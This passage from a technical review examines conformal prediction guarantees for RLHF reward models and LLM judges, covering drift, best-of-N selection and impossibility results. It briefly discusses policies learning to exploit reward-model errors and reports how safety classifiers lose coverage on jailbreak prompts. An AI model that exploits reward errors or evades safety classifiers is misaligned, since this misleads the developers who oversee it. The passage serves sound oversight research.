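Both runs finish at 10.8%, well within the guarantee. The first run is hard to imagine with preference labels, because q can fall to zero with so few misses only if the reward model is almost certain of its predictions and nearly always right for four rounds. Real reward models err often enough to keep q above 0.5. The second run is a more realistic worst case. As long as q stays at or above 0.5 in its last round, each of the 300 misses is a single-label set with the wrong label.

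Even in the second run, q can approach 1 only if people choose answers to which the reward model gives almost no probability, which means the model must become confidently wrong. This would be surprising in a stable setting, but it is less so after several rounds of training a policy to find high-reward answers, since some of those answers get high reward because of the model's mistakes.

The average is the same whichever round is bad, but the developer has four more rounds to fix the reward model after a bad first round and may release the policy after a bad fifth.

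Labelling comes before policy training in each round, so the comparisons in round five contain answers from the policy trained in round four. The labelled stream therefore never includes answers from the last policy, which is the one users will get. The count of 300 misses would be the same whether refitting corrected the errors behind them or the last policy exposed new ones.

### Labelled comparisons and optimised answers

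Even during a run, people see only a small share of the answers that shape the policy. Wolf and colleagues list settings of 6,000 steps per round of policy training, in batches of 32, with 256 new answers generated at a time and each used four times. These settings imply roughly 48,000 answers per round, compared with 1,000 labelled comparisons. The policy learned from the rewards of all 48,000 answers, and no labeller checked them.

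The coverage guarantee applies to the 1,000. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) similarly notes that a reward model can predict labels accurately on the answers people compared but be unreliable on those the optimised policy produces. Optimisation pushes the policy towards particular regions of the space of answers, so reliability matters most there.

Coverage and policy training also depend on different quantities. A prediction set depends on the gap between two rewards, while the policy is trained to maximise the reward of each answer. Suppose the reward model overrates every two-page answer by 3 points. If both answers in a comparison are two pages long, the error cancels out in the gap, and the prediction can be perfect. But training still rewards the policy for writing two pages instead of one. Once nearly all its answers are long, the labelled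 comparisons rarely reveal the error. A developer could catch it by pairing some of the policy's answers with shorter ones from an earlier policy.

**Selection makes rare errors common.** Suppose that 2% of a policy's answers contain a flaw that makes the reward model score them above every sound answer, while people always prefer the sound answer. If two answers are sampled at random, the chance that exactly one is flawed is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9%. If every such comparison counts as a miss, a round of 2,000 comparisons has about 78 misses from this flaw. The reward model can produce another 122 misses for other reasons and still meet the 10% target exactly.

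Now let the system write several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. It returns a flawed answer whenever there is at least one among the N:

| Answers sampled per prompt | Chance of a flawed answer after selection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 16 | 28% |
| 64 | 73% |

The reward model and the miss rate on the labelled comparisons are the same in every row. Training the policy on reward has a similar effect because it makes high-reward answers more frequent.

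Selecting the answer with the highest reward does not always do harm. Suppose the reward is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest reward among 16 answers then averages about 2.5, so the developer would overestimate the selected answer by about 1.25 points on average, but it would still be about 1.25 points better than a random one. Rare, large errors are more dangerous than this kind of noise, and a 10% allowance for misses can hide them most easily.

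Hahm and colleagues found that best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 20% to 60%. The share would have reached 97% if the keyword had been equally likely for every prompt and had always earned the highest reward. They also repeated the selection with four reward models from other sources, all of which scored answers without the keyword higher when the content was otherwise similar. The keyword still became more common because this policy's better answers contained it, so a more accurate reward model would not have prevented the increase.

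*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends watching for answers with unusually high reward but weak support from independent checks, and testing whether a policy improves by measures other than the reward model that trained it. The counterpart for a conformal method is to have people judge a random sample of the selected answers, much like audit labels, and to keep a separate threshold for these comparisons. In the example with 16 answers per prompt, pairing 200 selected answers with randomly sampled ones would reveal about 54 flawed selections, enough to make the problem obvious.

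### Weighting the data by the policy's own probabilities

The adaptive update doesn't require any information about why the data change. A developer who trains the policy has some of this information, because they can obtain the policy's probability for any answer. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) use such information in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* to guarantee coverage for the next case, averaged over repetitions of the whole process. The adaptive update instead guarantees the share of misses in the long run.

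Their starting point is the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction. Without exchangeability, the ranks are no longer equally likely. For someone who knows the data points but not their order, the chance that a given point came last is

total probability density of the orderings with that point last / total density of all orderings.

The method weights each score by this chance and sets the threshold at the weighted 90th percentile, with a cautious allowance for the unknown new score. The result holds for any data whose joint distribution has a density. However, the method is infeasible to compute in general, because the developer must know the joint density and even 20 data points have about 2.4 billion billion orderings.

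The practical version lets each new input depend on all earlier data, as happens when a model chooses what to learn from next. In RLHF, the developer would have to calculate how the policy changes the comparisons. The method handles only drift from the policy, because it requires people's choices between any two given answers to stay the same. The simpler weighting that Gibbs and Candès discuss has the same limitation.

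Suppose that 2% of 999 calibration comparisons, about 20, involve a new style of answer, and that training raises its share to 40%. Each of those comparisons then gets a weight of 20, and each of the others gets about 0.61. The new-style comparisons carry 40% of the total weight, and the whole set is about as informative as 120 equally weighted comparisons.

Weighting soon becomes useless as the policy moves further from the old one. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and under the old one. At 5 nats, a typical new answer is about 150 times as likely as before, so a calibration set of 1,000 old answers contains very few like it. At 200 nats, where true reward turned negative in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the typical ratio has 87 digits, so comparisons from the old policy contain practically no information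 about the new one.

The calibration labels must also be kept out of training. If they were used to train the policy, a different ordering of the data would have produced a different policy, and the developer would have to compute that policy's probabilities as well.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Prediction sets describe uncertainty about a policy's answers, but they do not make the policy safer. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use calibration data to decide how much a policy may change. They start with a policy the user knows to be safe and a record of how often its actions caused harm. The method then searches for a way to mix this policy with the newly optimised one while keeping the mixture's expected loss below a chosen limit.

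The record from the safe policy provides an estimate for any other policy, because

expected loss under the new policy = average of (new probability / safe probability) × loss, over the safe policy's actions.

A cap β on this ratio controls the mixture, which is nearly the safe policy when β is very small and nearly the optimised policy when β is large.

Suppose a safe policy gives bold answers to 10% of prompts and the optimised policy gives them to 60%. Bold answers are harmful in 20% of cases and cautious ones in 5%, so the safe policy does harm in 6.5% of cases and the optimised policy in 14%. The mixture weights each kind of answer by its share under the optimised policy or β times its share under the safe policy, whichever is smaller, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. At β = 2, the weights are 0.2 for bold answers and 0.4 for cautious ones, so a third of the answers are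 bold and the expected harm is 10%. At β = 3, the expected harm is 11.4%.

In practice the developer has to estimate these rates. Estimating the risk of many candidate policies and picking the boldest one that looks safe enough favours candidates whose risk the data happen to understate. If 20 candidates all have a true risk of 12%, and each gets an independent estimate from 200 cases, each has about a one in five chance of appearing to be at 10% or below, and at least one almost certainly will. The method of Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues searches upwards from the cautious end, with a correction for limited data, and continues only while all the caps it has considered meet the limit.

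The approach kept risk under control in tests on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. In the molecular task, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system spent fewer trials on designs that could not work.

For RLHF, the limit is attractive because it applies to what the policy does, whereas a conformal threshold only determines when the system asks a person. The conditions are demanding, though. The developer needs a policy already established as safe, outcomes for its answers, exact likelihood ratios and a bounded loss. The choice of cap must also be stable, meaning that replacing one calibration case would not change the result much. The environment must stay the same too, so a change in labellers' preferences would invalidate the calibration. The cap also allows the policy only a small step, since a ratio of at most 150 before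 rescaling corresponds to about 5 nats.

### When the data react too strongly

Repeated retraining might eventually stop changing the reward model. The model is then performatively stable, meaning that it is the best fit to the data its own use produces. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask whether prediction sets can have 90% coverage at such a point.

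The answer depends on how much the data distribution changes when the model changes. Total variation distance measures this change as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The data are L-sensitive if this distance is never more than L times the distance between the models that produced the two distributions.

If L is 1 or more, no method with limited data can guarantee, for every environment with that sensitivity, both coverage at the stable point and sets that are sometimes smaller than the full list of labels. The proof uses two environments that the method can't tell apart in time. In terms of preferences, suppose a model predicts that people choose A with probability θ, and that its use influences them slightly. In the first environment, they then choose A with probability θ + 0.01, capped at 0.99, and in the second with probability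 θ − 0.01, but never below 0.01.

Starting from θ = 0.5, people choose A 51% of the time in the first environment and 49% in the second. Telling the two apart reliably takes several thousand labels. If the developer has more labels, the proof still works with an influence smaller than 0.01. When the developer refits the model perfectly each time, after 49 rounds θ reaches 0.99 in the first environment and 0.01 in the second, so people almost always choose A in the first and B in the second. A developer who doesn't know which environment is the true one can guarantee the required coverage at both endpoints only by predicting the set {A, B}.

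The adaptive update's guarantee holds in both environments because it concerns average coverage over the run and can be met with two-label sets. The impossibility result rules out a coverage guarantee for all loops with L above 1, but coverage may still hold in a particular loop.

If L is below 1, useful guarantees are possible but require more data. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as large at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as large at L = 0.9. The guarantees hold only if the developer knows L and a stable model exists.

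There is reason to doubt that RLHF meets these conditions. Wolf and colleagues note that a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the policy, so the theory of performative prediction doesn't guarantee that their rounds converge. When there are two possible answers, the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β (the coefficient from the RLHF objective, not the cap above) shifts its log-odds between them by 1/β for every point of reward. If the answers start out equally likely and β is 0.0001, as in their experiments, a change of 0.001 in the reward gap raises one answer's share from 50% to 99.995%. Measured against the reward gap, L stays below 1 only if β is above 0.25. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, which makes the policy less sensitive to changes in reward, and L also depends on how one measures the distance between models.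 Even so, the usual procedure does nothing to keep L below 1.

| Approach | What it controls | What the developer must know | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive update | share of misses among labelled comparisons | nothing about the drift | every outcome is observed |
| Weighting, by Prinster, Stanton and colleagues | coverage of the next comparison | how the policy changes the comparisons | people's choices between given answers do not change |
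| Policy control, by Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues | expected loss of the policy in use | a safe policy, its record and likelihood ratios | the environment does not change |
| Equilibrium coverage, by Mahrous and Di Pietro | coverage once retraining has settled | the sensitivity L | L is below 1 and a stable model exists |

Mahrous and Di Pietro show that if the calibration data come from one deployed model and the test data from another, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This bound is useful even to a developer who cannot estimate L. If the distance is 0.1, calibrating on round five's comparisons before releasing a newly trained policy could reduce coverage from 90% to 80%, and the distance may be much larger for long answers. Fresh comparisons from the final policy bring the distance to zero if the prompts and labellers match those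 in use. With 2,000 of them, the developer could measure a miss rate near 10% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. That takes as many labels as a whole round, and the developer has to avoid using them to train the policy again before release.

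## Tests of conformal methods on reward models and AI evaluation

Most published tests of conformal methods on preference data split one dataset at random and calibrate once on one part, so the calibration and test data are exchangeable. Such a test can reveal a poor score or a faulty implementation, but it can't show what happens when the policy, the labellers or their preferences change. The few tests with changing data come from related problems.

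### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of a person to compare answers. As with a reward model, the system must then either act on the verdict or ask a person.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested this with four judge models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 2,000 human-labelled comparisons from each of three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena) and removed ties. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so each judge saw every pair in both orders. If it gave A a probability of 0.9 in first place and 0.5 in second place, the method used the average, 0.7. The uncertainty score is the entropy of that average, which is highest at 0.5. The system accepts a verdict if its score is below a fixed threshold, the largest one at which the calibration data satisfy

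errors − 0.1 × accepted verdicts ≤ −1.

If the judge accepts 400 calibration comparisons, at most 39 of those verdicts may be wrong. Each accepted error adds 0.9 to the left side and each accepted correct verdict subtracts 0.1, the same proportions as in the adaptive update. Unlike in that update, escalated comparisons add nothing, so the rule directly targets the error rate among single-label sets.

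With a target error rate of 10%, 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong over 1,000 random splits. The method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler baselines under the same limit. The results are good, but the accompanying theorem is too strong. It guarantees an error rate of at most 10% among accepted verdicts for any exchangeable data. If a judge is wrong 30% of the time regardless of its uncertainty score, the rule still finds an acceptable threshold by luck in about 3% of calibrations, and 30% of the verdicts it then accepts are wrong. Any method that ever accepts this judge's verdicts has the same 30% error rate among them. The example is artificial, and an informative score makes such lucky thresholds much less likely.

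*Trust or Escalate* (2024) lets the user also set a tolerated chance that the calibration fails. It aims to agree with the majority of human annotators, and it can pass a comparison from one judge model to another. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) similarly evaluates uncertain cases in a second way before abstaining. Its observed error among accepted verdicts was at or below the target in every configuration, but it leaves subjective questions, which preference labels usually involve, to future work.

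*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) instead sets its error target over all comparisons, including those for which an unsure judge returns {A, B}. The errors can therefore concentrate in the few comparisons that the judge decides. A "10% error" can refer to either of the two rates, depending on the method.

Judges can also rate single answers. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied nine conformal methods to such ratings, using half of each dataset for calibration and repeating the random split 30 times. For 1,600 news summaries rated by GPT-4o mini, one method covered between 89% and 91% of the human ratings on each of four criteria. The results were much worse on four sets of about 200 reasoning answers. One method covered only 69% to 79% of the ratings. Another covered 95% to 97%, but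 its intervals averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5, where an interval 4 points wide includes every possible rating.

The low coverage probably arose because the implementation departed from the theorem's conditions, perhaps by fitting a model and calibrating it on the same cases. Small calibration sets don't explain it, because with a random split, exact split conformal prediction averages at least 90% coverage even with 100 calibration cases.

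### Conformal weights in reward modelling

Two studies bring conformal prediction into training itself, where it decides how much an answer or a label should count.

*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a preference label more weight if the two answers it compares seem reliable. The method scores how unusual each answer is for the model that wrote it. If the model's token probabilities are available, the score is the answer's negative log-probability. Otherwise, the method samples several answers and uses their frequency, their similarity and the spread of the sample. It builds sets of answers with 50% and 80% coverage and weights each pair by which sets its two answers belong to.

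The tests used three datasets (summaries, general instructions and answers based on web searches) and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Other language models supplied the preference labels. Calibration used a fixed set of 100 cases per dataset. GPT-4o graded answer quality out of 100, and the weights raised the average score by 0.31 to 1.62 points compared with ordinary training. In direct comparisons on the summaries, GPT-4o preferred the weighted model's answer 56% to 64% of the time.

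The gains are small but consistent. It is less clear whether conformal prediction caused them, because Chen and colleagues do not report how often their sets contained a correct answer. With 100 calibration cases, the true coverage of an 80% set typically varies by four percentage points. The reasoning also has a gap, because a set can reach higher coverage by including more answers. Membership in the 80% set is therefore weak evidence that a particular answer is reliable, and it does not directly measure whether a person would choose A or B.

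*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) proposed giving a reward less weight when the reward model's estimate is uncertain. Many developers train a policy by sampling a group of answers to one prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average. In the paper's example, a padded answer gets a reward of 20 and pulls the average up to 9. A good, short answer with a reward of 8 is then below average, so training discourages it. The method gives each reward a prediction interval and reduces the influence of rewards with wide intervals.

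The reward model predicts quantiles, which divide the range of possible rewards into bins of equal probability. The score is the number of neighbouring bins needed to reach the true rating, starting from the narrowest stretch. Pan and colleagues calibrate once, on a fifth of the training data, before policy training starts. Conformal prediction therefore sets the width of the intervals but does not correct them when the policy begins to produce different answers. They acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable, and they leave adaptive calibration to future work.

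The main experiment predicts ratings in three datasets and keeps the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty under each method. The new method explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best competitor on each. Adaptive conformal inference, another baseline, explained 47.6%, 67.8% and 90.5%. These results do not test whether it maintains coverage over time, which is its purpose, because the test sets were static and the experiment measured how well interval widths ranked the answers. The abstract also claims less reward hacking and better alignment, but the main results do not include a trained policy.

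The conversion from intervals to weights also contains an error. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The printed formula divides the full width by 1.645, which doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the estimated noise variance. If a reward has a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, its weight should be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The inflated noise reduces the weight to 0.5, and the same error lowers the estimate of the signal. The method therefore discounts uncertain rewards more than it should under its own model.

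*RewardUQ* compares alternatives to conformal prediction, namely ensembles of reward models, whose disagreement measures uncertainty, and Bayesian methods. Each method produces an interval for the reward of each answer. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for answers A and B do not overlap, which is similar to having a conformal set with only one label. If 40% of all comparisons are confident and correct and 5% are confident and wrong, the error rate among confident predictions is 5/45, or about 11%.

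In the comparison, the reward model's size and starting point mattered most, and many earlier studies would have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modelling. This suggests improving the reward model before refining the threshold rule for escalation. But the intervals have no coverage guarantee, and an evaluation on fixed data cannot show whether the methods would rank the same after the policy changes.

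### Recalibration after the data change

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. It uses the same score, 90% coverage target and abstention rule as the running example. After an alarm signals a change in the data, the method reweights 300 old calibration cases so that those resembling the new prompts count more. This requires no new labels. Leong leaves the adaptive update to future work.

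The weights come from a simple model trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones using the classifier's internal representation of each prompt. The new prompts were either paraphrases of harmful prompts or jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards) from public collections. The table shows coverage before and after reweighting.

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, with 32 dimensions |
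|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 39.5% → 78.5% | 82.5% → 98.5% | – |
| Text-Moderation | 36.5% → 37.0% | 79.0% → 81.0% | – |
| Llama Guard | 17.5% → 19.0% | 54.0% → 56.0% | 88.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 19.0% → 19.5% | 69.0% → 76.5% | 89.5% |

Recalibration helped DeBERTa, but for the other three models the weights collapsed to a single value. Their representations have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and with so few prompts the simple model could separate old from new perfectly. Every old case then looked equally unlike the new prompts and got the lowest permitted weight, 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they left the calibration scores as they were. The small remaining gains came at least partly from the formula, which gives the new prompt a weight of 1 and so moves the threshold from about the 90th to the 93rd percentile.

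Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions fixed the method for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, though Leong tested this fix only on the jailbreaks. The method failed again for ShieldGemma at 64 dimensions and for both models at 128. A reward model's representations also have many dimensions, so a developer who reweights old comparisons should check for the same failure.

Even the successful results need caution, because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. The label proportions therefore changed along with the wording, which this kind of reweighting is not designed to handle. Leong also did not measure set sizes, so DeBERTa's 98.5% may be largely due to sets containing both labels, which would mean more work for people.

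*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applies the adaptive update to hourly quality scores for 50 AI agents. Each quality score combines benchmark results, adoption, public sentiment and signs of active development. The task is to forecast an agent's quality score some hours ahead. The conformal score is the size of the forecast error, and the target coverage is 80%.

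After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and settled over the next 48 hours. Intervals with fixed calibration kept their width and lost coverage. In quiet periods the adaptive intervals were 8% wider. A release resembles the start of an RLHF round, so a developer would want this behaviour. But the paper illustrates only one event, and it reports the change in width without the miss rate that followed. The update as printed also uses the outcome of the current forecast immediately, although the outcome of a 24-hour forecast isn't known until the next day.

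Some of Gao and colleagues' other figures conflict. They report that fixed calibration gave average coverage of 80.4% across the 50 agents, with five agents below 75%. Elsewhere they report coverage of 80% for 35 stable agents and 64.6% for 15 volatile ones, which averages 75.4%, and say that 11 of the volatile agents fell below 75%. Separate thresholds for the two groups raised the volatile group's coverage to 80.4%, with intervals 22% wider.

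Gao and colleagues also rank pairs of agents, abstaining when the interval for the difference in scores includes zero. At a 20% target, the system ranked 847 of 1,225 pairs. They claim that at most 20% of the ranked pairs are in the wrong order, but the interval's guarantee allows misses in 20% of all pairs, or 245. As with single-label sets, the misses could all be among the ranked pairs, in which case 29% of those would be wrong.

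### What a direct test would need

A search found no study that runs the adaptive update through successive rounds of RLHF, though one may exist. The closest is *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026), which applies the update while reinforcement learning searches for neural-network designs suited to particular hardware. As in RLHF, the learner's own progress changes the data, but the outcomes are measurements of designs, so there are no labellers who can disagree or change their minds. *Careful Judge* (2026) is closer in subject, since people and a model share the judging and the model learns as labels arrive. It aims to control risk at every step, which it contrasts with the adaptive update's time-averaged coverage.

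*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) shows one useful way to measure drift. It logged the correctness of all 25,600 answers that a small language model wrote during a 100-step training run and compared it with the rewards the answers received. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout. Correctness could be logged because the questions had an answer key, whereas people have to supply the outcomes for preferences.

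A direct test could run for five rounds of 2,000 comparisons each, plus 2,000 more from the final policy. People would label every comparison, but the update would use only the labels that a real system would have collected from escalations and audits. The researchers would keep the rest to score the method, because audits alone would provide too few labels. If 35% of prediction sets have a single label, auditing 5% of them gives about 35 labels per round, and the estimated error rate would have a standard error of 7.6 percentage points.

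For each round, the test would have to report at least the following. The last column assumes that outcomes are independent and that the system acts alone on 700 of the 2,000 comparisons, getting 28.6% of those wrong.

| Measurement | Calculation | Expected value and typical chance variation |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses / all comparisons | 10% ± 0.7 points |
| Misses just after a refit | misses in the first 200 comparisons | 20 ± 4 |
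| Errors among single-label sets | wrong single-label sets / single-label sets | 28.6% ± 1.7 points |
| Escalation rate | two-label and empty sets / all comparisons | 65% ± 1.1 points |
| Audit cost | audit labels, beside the labels from escalation | 35 ± 6, beside 1,300 |

The second row matters because the average over a whole round can hide a bad start. If the miss rate doubles to 20% in the first 200 comparisons, the 20 extra misses are nearly five times the typical chance variation, but they raise the rate for the whole round by only one percentage point. Empty sets need a separate count because they are misses on which the system never acts.

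Tests should compare the adaptive update with at least three baselines: a threshold fixed after the first round, a threshold recalibrated in every round, and a repeating cycle of nine full sets and one empty one. The cycle would meet the target miss rate exactly while escalating every case, so including it is a quick way to check that the other measurements detect this failure. Each method should also use the same number of human labels, counting any held out of training for recalibration. Otherwise, a method could look more accurate only because it used more human labels.

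If the reward model trains on every label, the threshold has no effect on the policy, and researchers can test all the methods on one recorded run. A real system would train only on the labels it collected. Each method would then produce its own reward model, policy and later comparisons, so each would need a separate run. Reusing one run takes far fewer resources, but only separate runs can show whether escalation leaves the reward model with too few labels for answers wrongly classified as easy.

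The researchers should also create drift deliberately, for example by changing the labelling instructions before round three in half of the runs. Comparing the two halves would show how quickly each method responds to drift that comes from the labellers rather than the policy. Several runs are needed anyway, because the rounds within a run depend on each other. Eight runs, the number of random seeds in most of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, would require 96,000 human labels for a single method if no labels were shared. Simulated labellers could label most of the runs, and people could label one or two as a check.

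The adaptive update would be worth using if, with the same number of human labels, it produced fewer wrong single-label sets than recalibration in the first few hundred comparisons after each refit. A test showing only that it matched the 10% average would confirm a result that is already proven.

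## What the guarantee says about one high-stakes judgment

Suppose a user asks a language model whether two medicines are safe to take together. The policy writes two answers. A says they are safe, and B advises asking a pharmacist first. The reward model gives A a probability of 0.85 and the threshold q is 0.8, so the prediction set is {A} and the system sends A without asking a person. So far, 10% of the prediction sets have been misses. The adaptive update does not support the conclusion that A therefore has a 90% chance of being the right answer.

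### Four statements about a miss

Four statements are easy to confuse here.

| Statement | In the example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run share of misses | about 10% of all prediction sets miss | the adaptive update, if the system observes every outcome |
| Chance of a miss at this step | given the past, the next set has a 10% chance of missing, whatever comparison comes up | assumptions about how the data change |
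| Chance for cases like this one | sets for questions about combining medicines have a 10% chance of missing | a choice of group, and enough labels from it |
| Whether this judgment is right | people would prefer A | a person's judgment of this comparison |

The long-run share does not determine the chance at this step, because stretches with too many misses can offset stretches with too few. The chance at this step is also an average over all the comparisons that might come up, so it may not hold for the particular comparison being judged. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

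The chance of a miss also depends on the size of the set. Once the developer sees that the set is {A}, the relevant error rate is the one for single-label sets, which is usually above 10% when the overall miss rate is on target.

Even if the 10% miss rate were correct for this exact comparison, this judgment could still be one of the misses. Labels also record only what people prefer, so if labellers like the reassuring answer, the prediction set can cover A even when A is dangerous.

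Gibbs and Candès introduce their method with the examples of self-driving cars and parole decisions, where a single error can do serious harm. Their assumption-free theorem limits only the long-run share of errors, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a single decision.

### Coverage for the exact case is impossible

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee that its sets have a 90% chance of containing the label for every single comparison. Vovk (2012) proved this in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapting an argument by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. The result holds even when all comparisons are independent draws from one distribution, so drift can only make the problem harder.

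The proof compares two worlds. In the first, people nearly always prefer A in the comparison about the medicines, and this exact comparison practically never appears in the data. The second world is the same except that one draw in a million is replaced by this comparison with the label B. When the comparison comes up in the second world, the label is therefore almost always B, so a method with 90% coverage for every case must include B at least 90% of the time.

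Suppose the method has 1,000 labelled comparisons to learn from. The chance that they include a special draw is at most 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases the data look the same in both worlds, so the method must also include B in the first world at least 89.9% of the time. As the special draw becomes rarer, this bound approaches 90%. The same argument applies to A.

Each label must therefore be in the set at least 90% of the time, so the set contains both labels at least 80% of the time and at least 1.8 labels on average. If the method only drops the label to which the reward model assigns the lower probability, the system can act alone at most 10% of the time. A developer who counted every single-label set as a miss would get the same share.

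Angelopoulos and colleagues stress in their textbook how general the result is. A method that is valid for every distribution has to allow for the special draw even when there is none, so it can't give large sets only for strange distributions and small ones for well-behaved data. It can do no better than the coin-tossing method described earlier, which returns both labels or none at random.

Strictly, the theorem requires each exact case to have probability zero. Text does not meet this condition, because there are only finitely many prompts and answers of a given length. The argument still works if the probability of the exact comparison is far below one in a million, as it surely is for two page-long answers. It fails for comparisons that recur often. A developer could calibrate a separate threshold for each of those, but with a 10% target, the threshold cannot exclude anything until the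 developer has at least nine earlier labels of the same comparison.

**Weaker requirements have a similar problem.** Barber and colleagues ask for coverage only in groups that make up at least a share δ of all cases, without naming the groups in advance. An overall miss rate of at most αδ is enough, because even if every miss falls in one such group, that group's miss rate is at most α. To limit misses to 10% in every group with at least a 1% share, this method requires an overall miss rate of at most 0.1%. At the 28.6% error rate used in earlier examples, the system can act alone on only 35 of 10,000 comparisons.

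Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better. They avoid this limit by restricting the groups, for example to patients who are similar by some measure of distance. A richer family of groups requires wider prediction intervals. The 2020 review *Conformal Prediction* describes an earlier compromise of this kind by Lei and Wasserman, called local validity, which lies between average coverage and coverage for the exact case.

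*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) mentions another relaxation, which multiplies each case's deviation from 90% coverage by a weight that depends on the case and requires the weighted average to be zero. This helps only if the developer limits which weights are allowed, because requiring a zero average for all possible weights would again require coverage for the exact case.

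### The reference class problem

Restricting the groups leaves the developer to decide which group a comparison belongs to. Suppose the records show the following.

| Group containing the comparison about the medicines | Comparisons | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Medical prompts | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Prompts judged by the same pool of labellers | 2,000 | 80 | 4% |
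| Medical prompts judged by that pool | 30 | 2 | 6.7% |

All four rates are correct for their groups, but none is the single correct miss rate for this comparison. The last group is the most specific, but it contains only 30 comparisons, two of them misses, so its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. A group that contains only this comparison has a miss rate of either 0% or 100%, and nobody knows which until a person judges it.

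Philosophers call this the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and its probability seems to depend on which class we choose. The problem is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, but Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of it also arise for the other main interpretations.

The impossibility theorem adds a statistical difficulty to the philosophical one. Even a developer who chose the narrowest class would have no data for it. Broader groups have data, but someone has to choose them, and the coverage guarantee holds whether or not the choice is sensible. For the medicines, grouping by how dangerous the drugs are would probably be more relevant than grouping by answer length, but that is a medical judgment that can't be made from the miss rates.

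### Misses with unequal costs

The long-run guarantee also counts every miss equally. Suppose the system makes 10,000 judgments with a stricter target of 1%, so that it may miss 100 times. For ten of the judgments, an error would be catastrophic. The system can miss all ten, along with 90 harmless ones, and still meet its target exactly.

If an ordinary miss does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophic one does 1,000, then 100 ordinary misses do 100 units of harm, while 90 ordinary and ten catastrophic misses do 10,090. Over 10,000 judgments, the miss rate is 1% in both cases. The finite-sample bound allows even more misses, up to 301, because it adds a margin to the 100 misses allowed by the 1% target. At a step size of 0.005, that margin is 201 misses regardless of the target.

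The system could even miss all ten critical cases and no others. Its miss rate would then be 0.1%, far below the target, and the update would lower q by 0.005 × 90 = 0.45 in total. As a result, the system would ask people less often after those ten misses than before them.

There is little reason to expect the 100 misses to fall at random. Critical cases are often unusual, so the reward model was trained on few like them, and a policy trained for high reward may learn to give exactly the answers that the reward model scores wrongly. An adversary who wants to cause harm would look for those answers too. Even if the misses did fall at random, there would be a 9.6% chance that they included at least one of the ten critical cases, though the chance that they included all ten would be negligible.

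### Tracking losses instead of misses

An obvious repair is to let costly errors move the threshold further. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, replace the miss in the update with a loss of the developer's choosing:

new q = old q + η × (loss − r),

where r is the target for the average loss. They call the method rolling risk control. With a loss of 1 for each miss and 0 otherwise, it is the ordinary adaptive update.

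The guarantee again holds for any sequence, with the same two-step proof, if losses lie between 0 and B, a set with both labels has zero loss, and an empty set has a loss above r. The developer has to assign the empty set's loss artificially, because an empty set goes to a person and does little harm.

As before, q can rise only from below 1 and fall only from 0 or above. A rise now adds at most η(B − r) and a fall subtracts at most ηr, so q stays in an interval of length 1 + ηB. Adding up the updates over T comparisons gives

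|average loss − r| ≤ (1 + ηB) / (ηT) = (1/η + B) / T.

For B = 1 and η = 0.005, this is the familiar 201/T. Feldman and colleagues get a somewhat larger constant, 1/η + 4B, because they also allow negative losses. (The main text of their paper leaves out a division by the step size that the appendix includes.)

The largest possible loss adds directly to the bound. The table uses a step size of 0.005, a target average loss of 0.1 and a starting threshold of 0.7.

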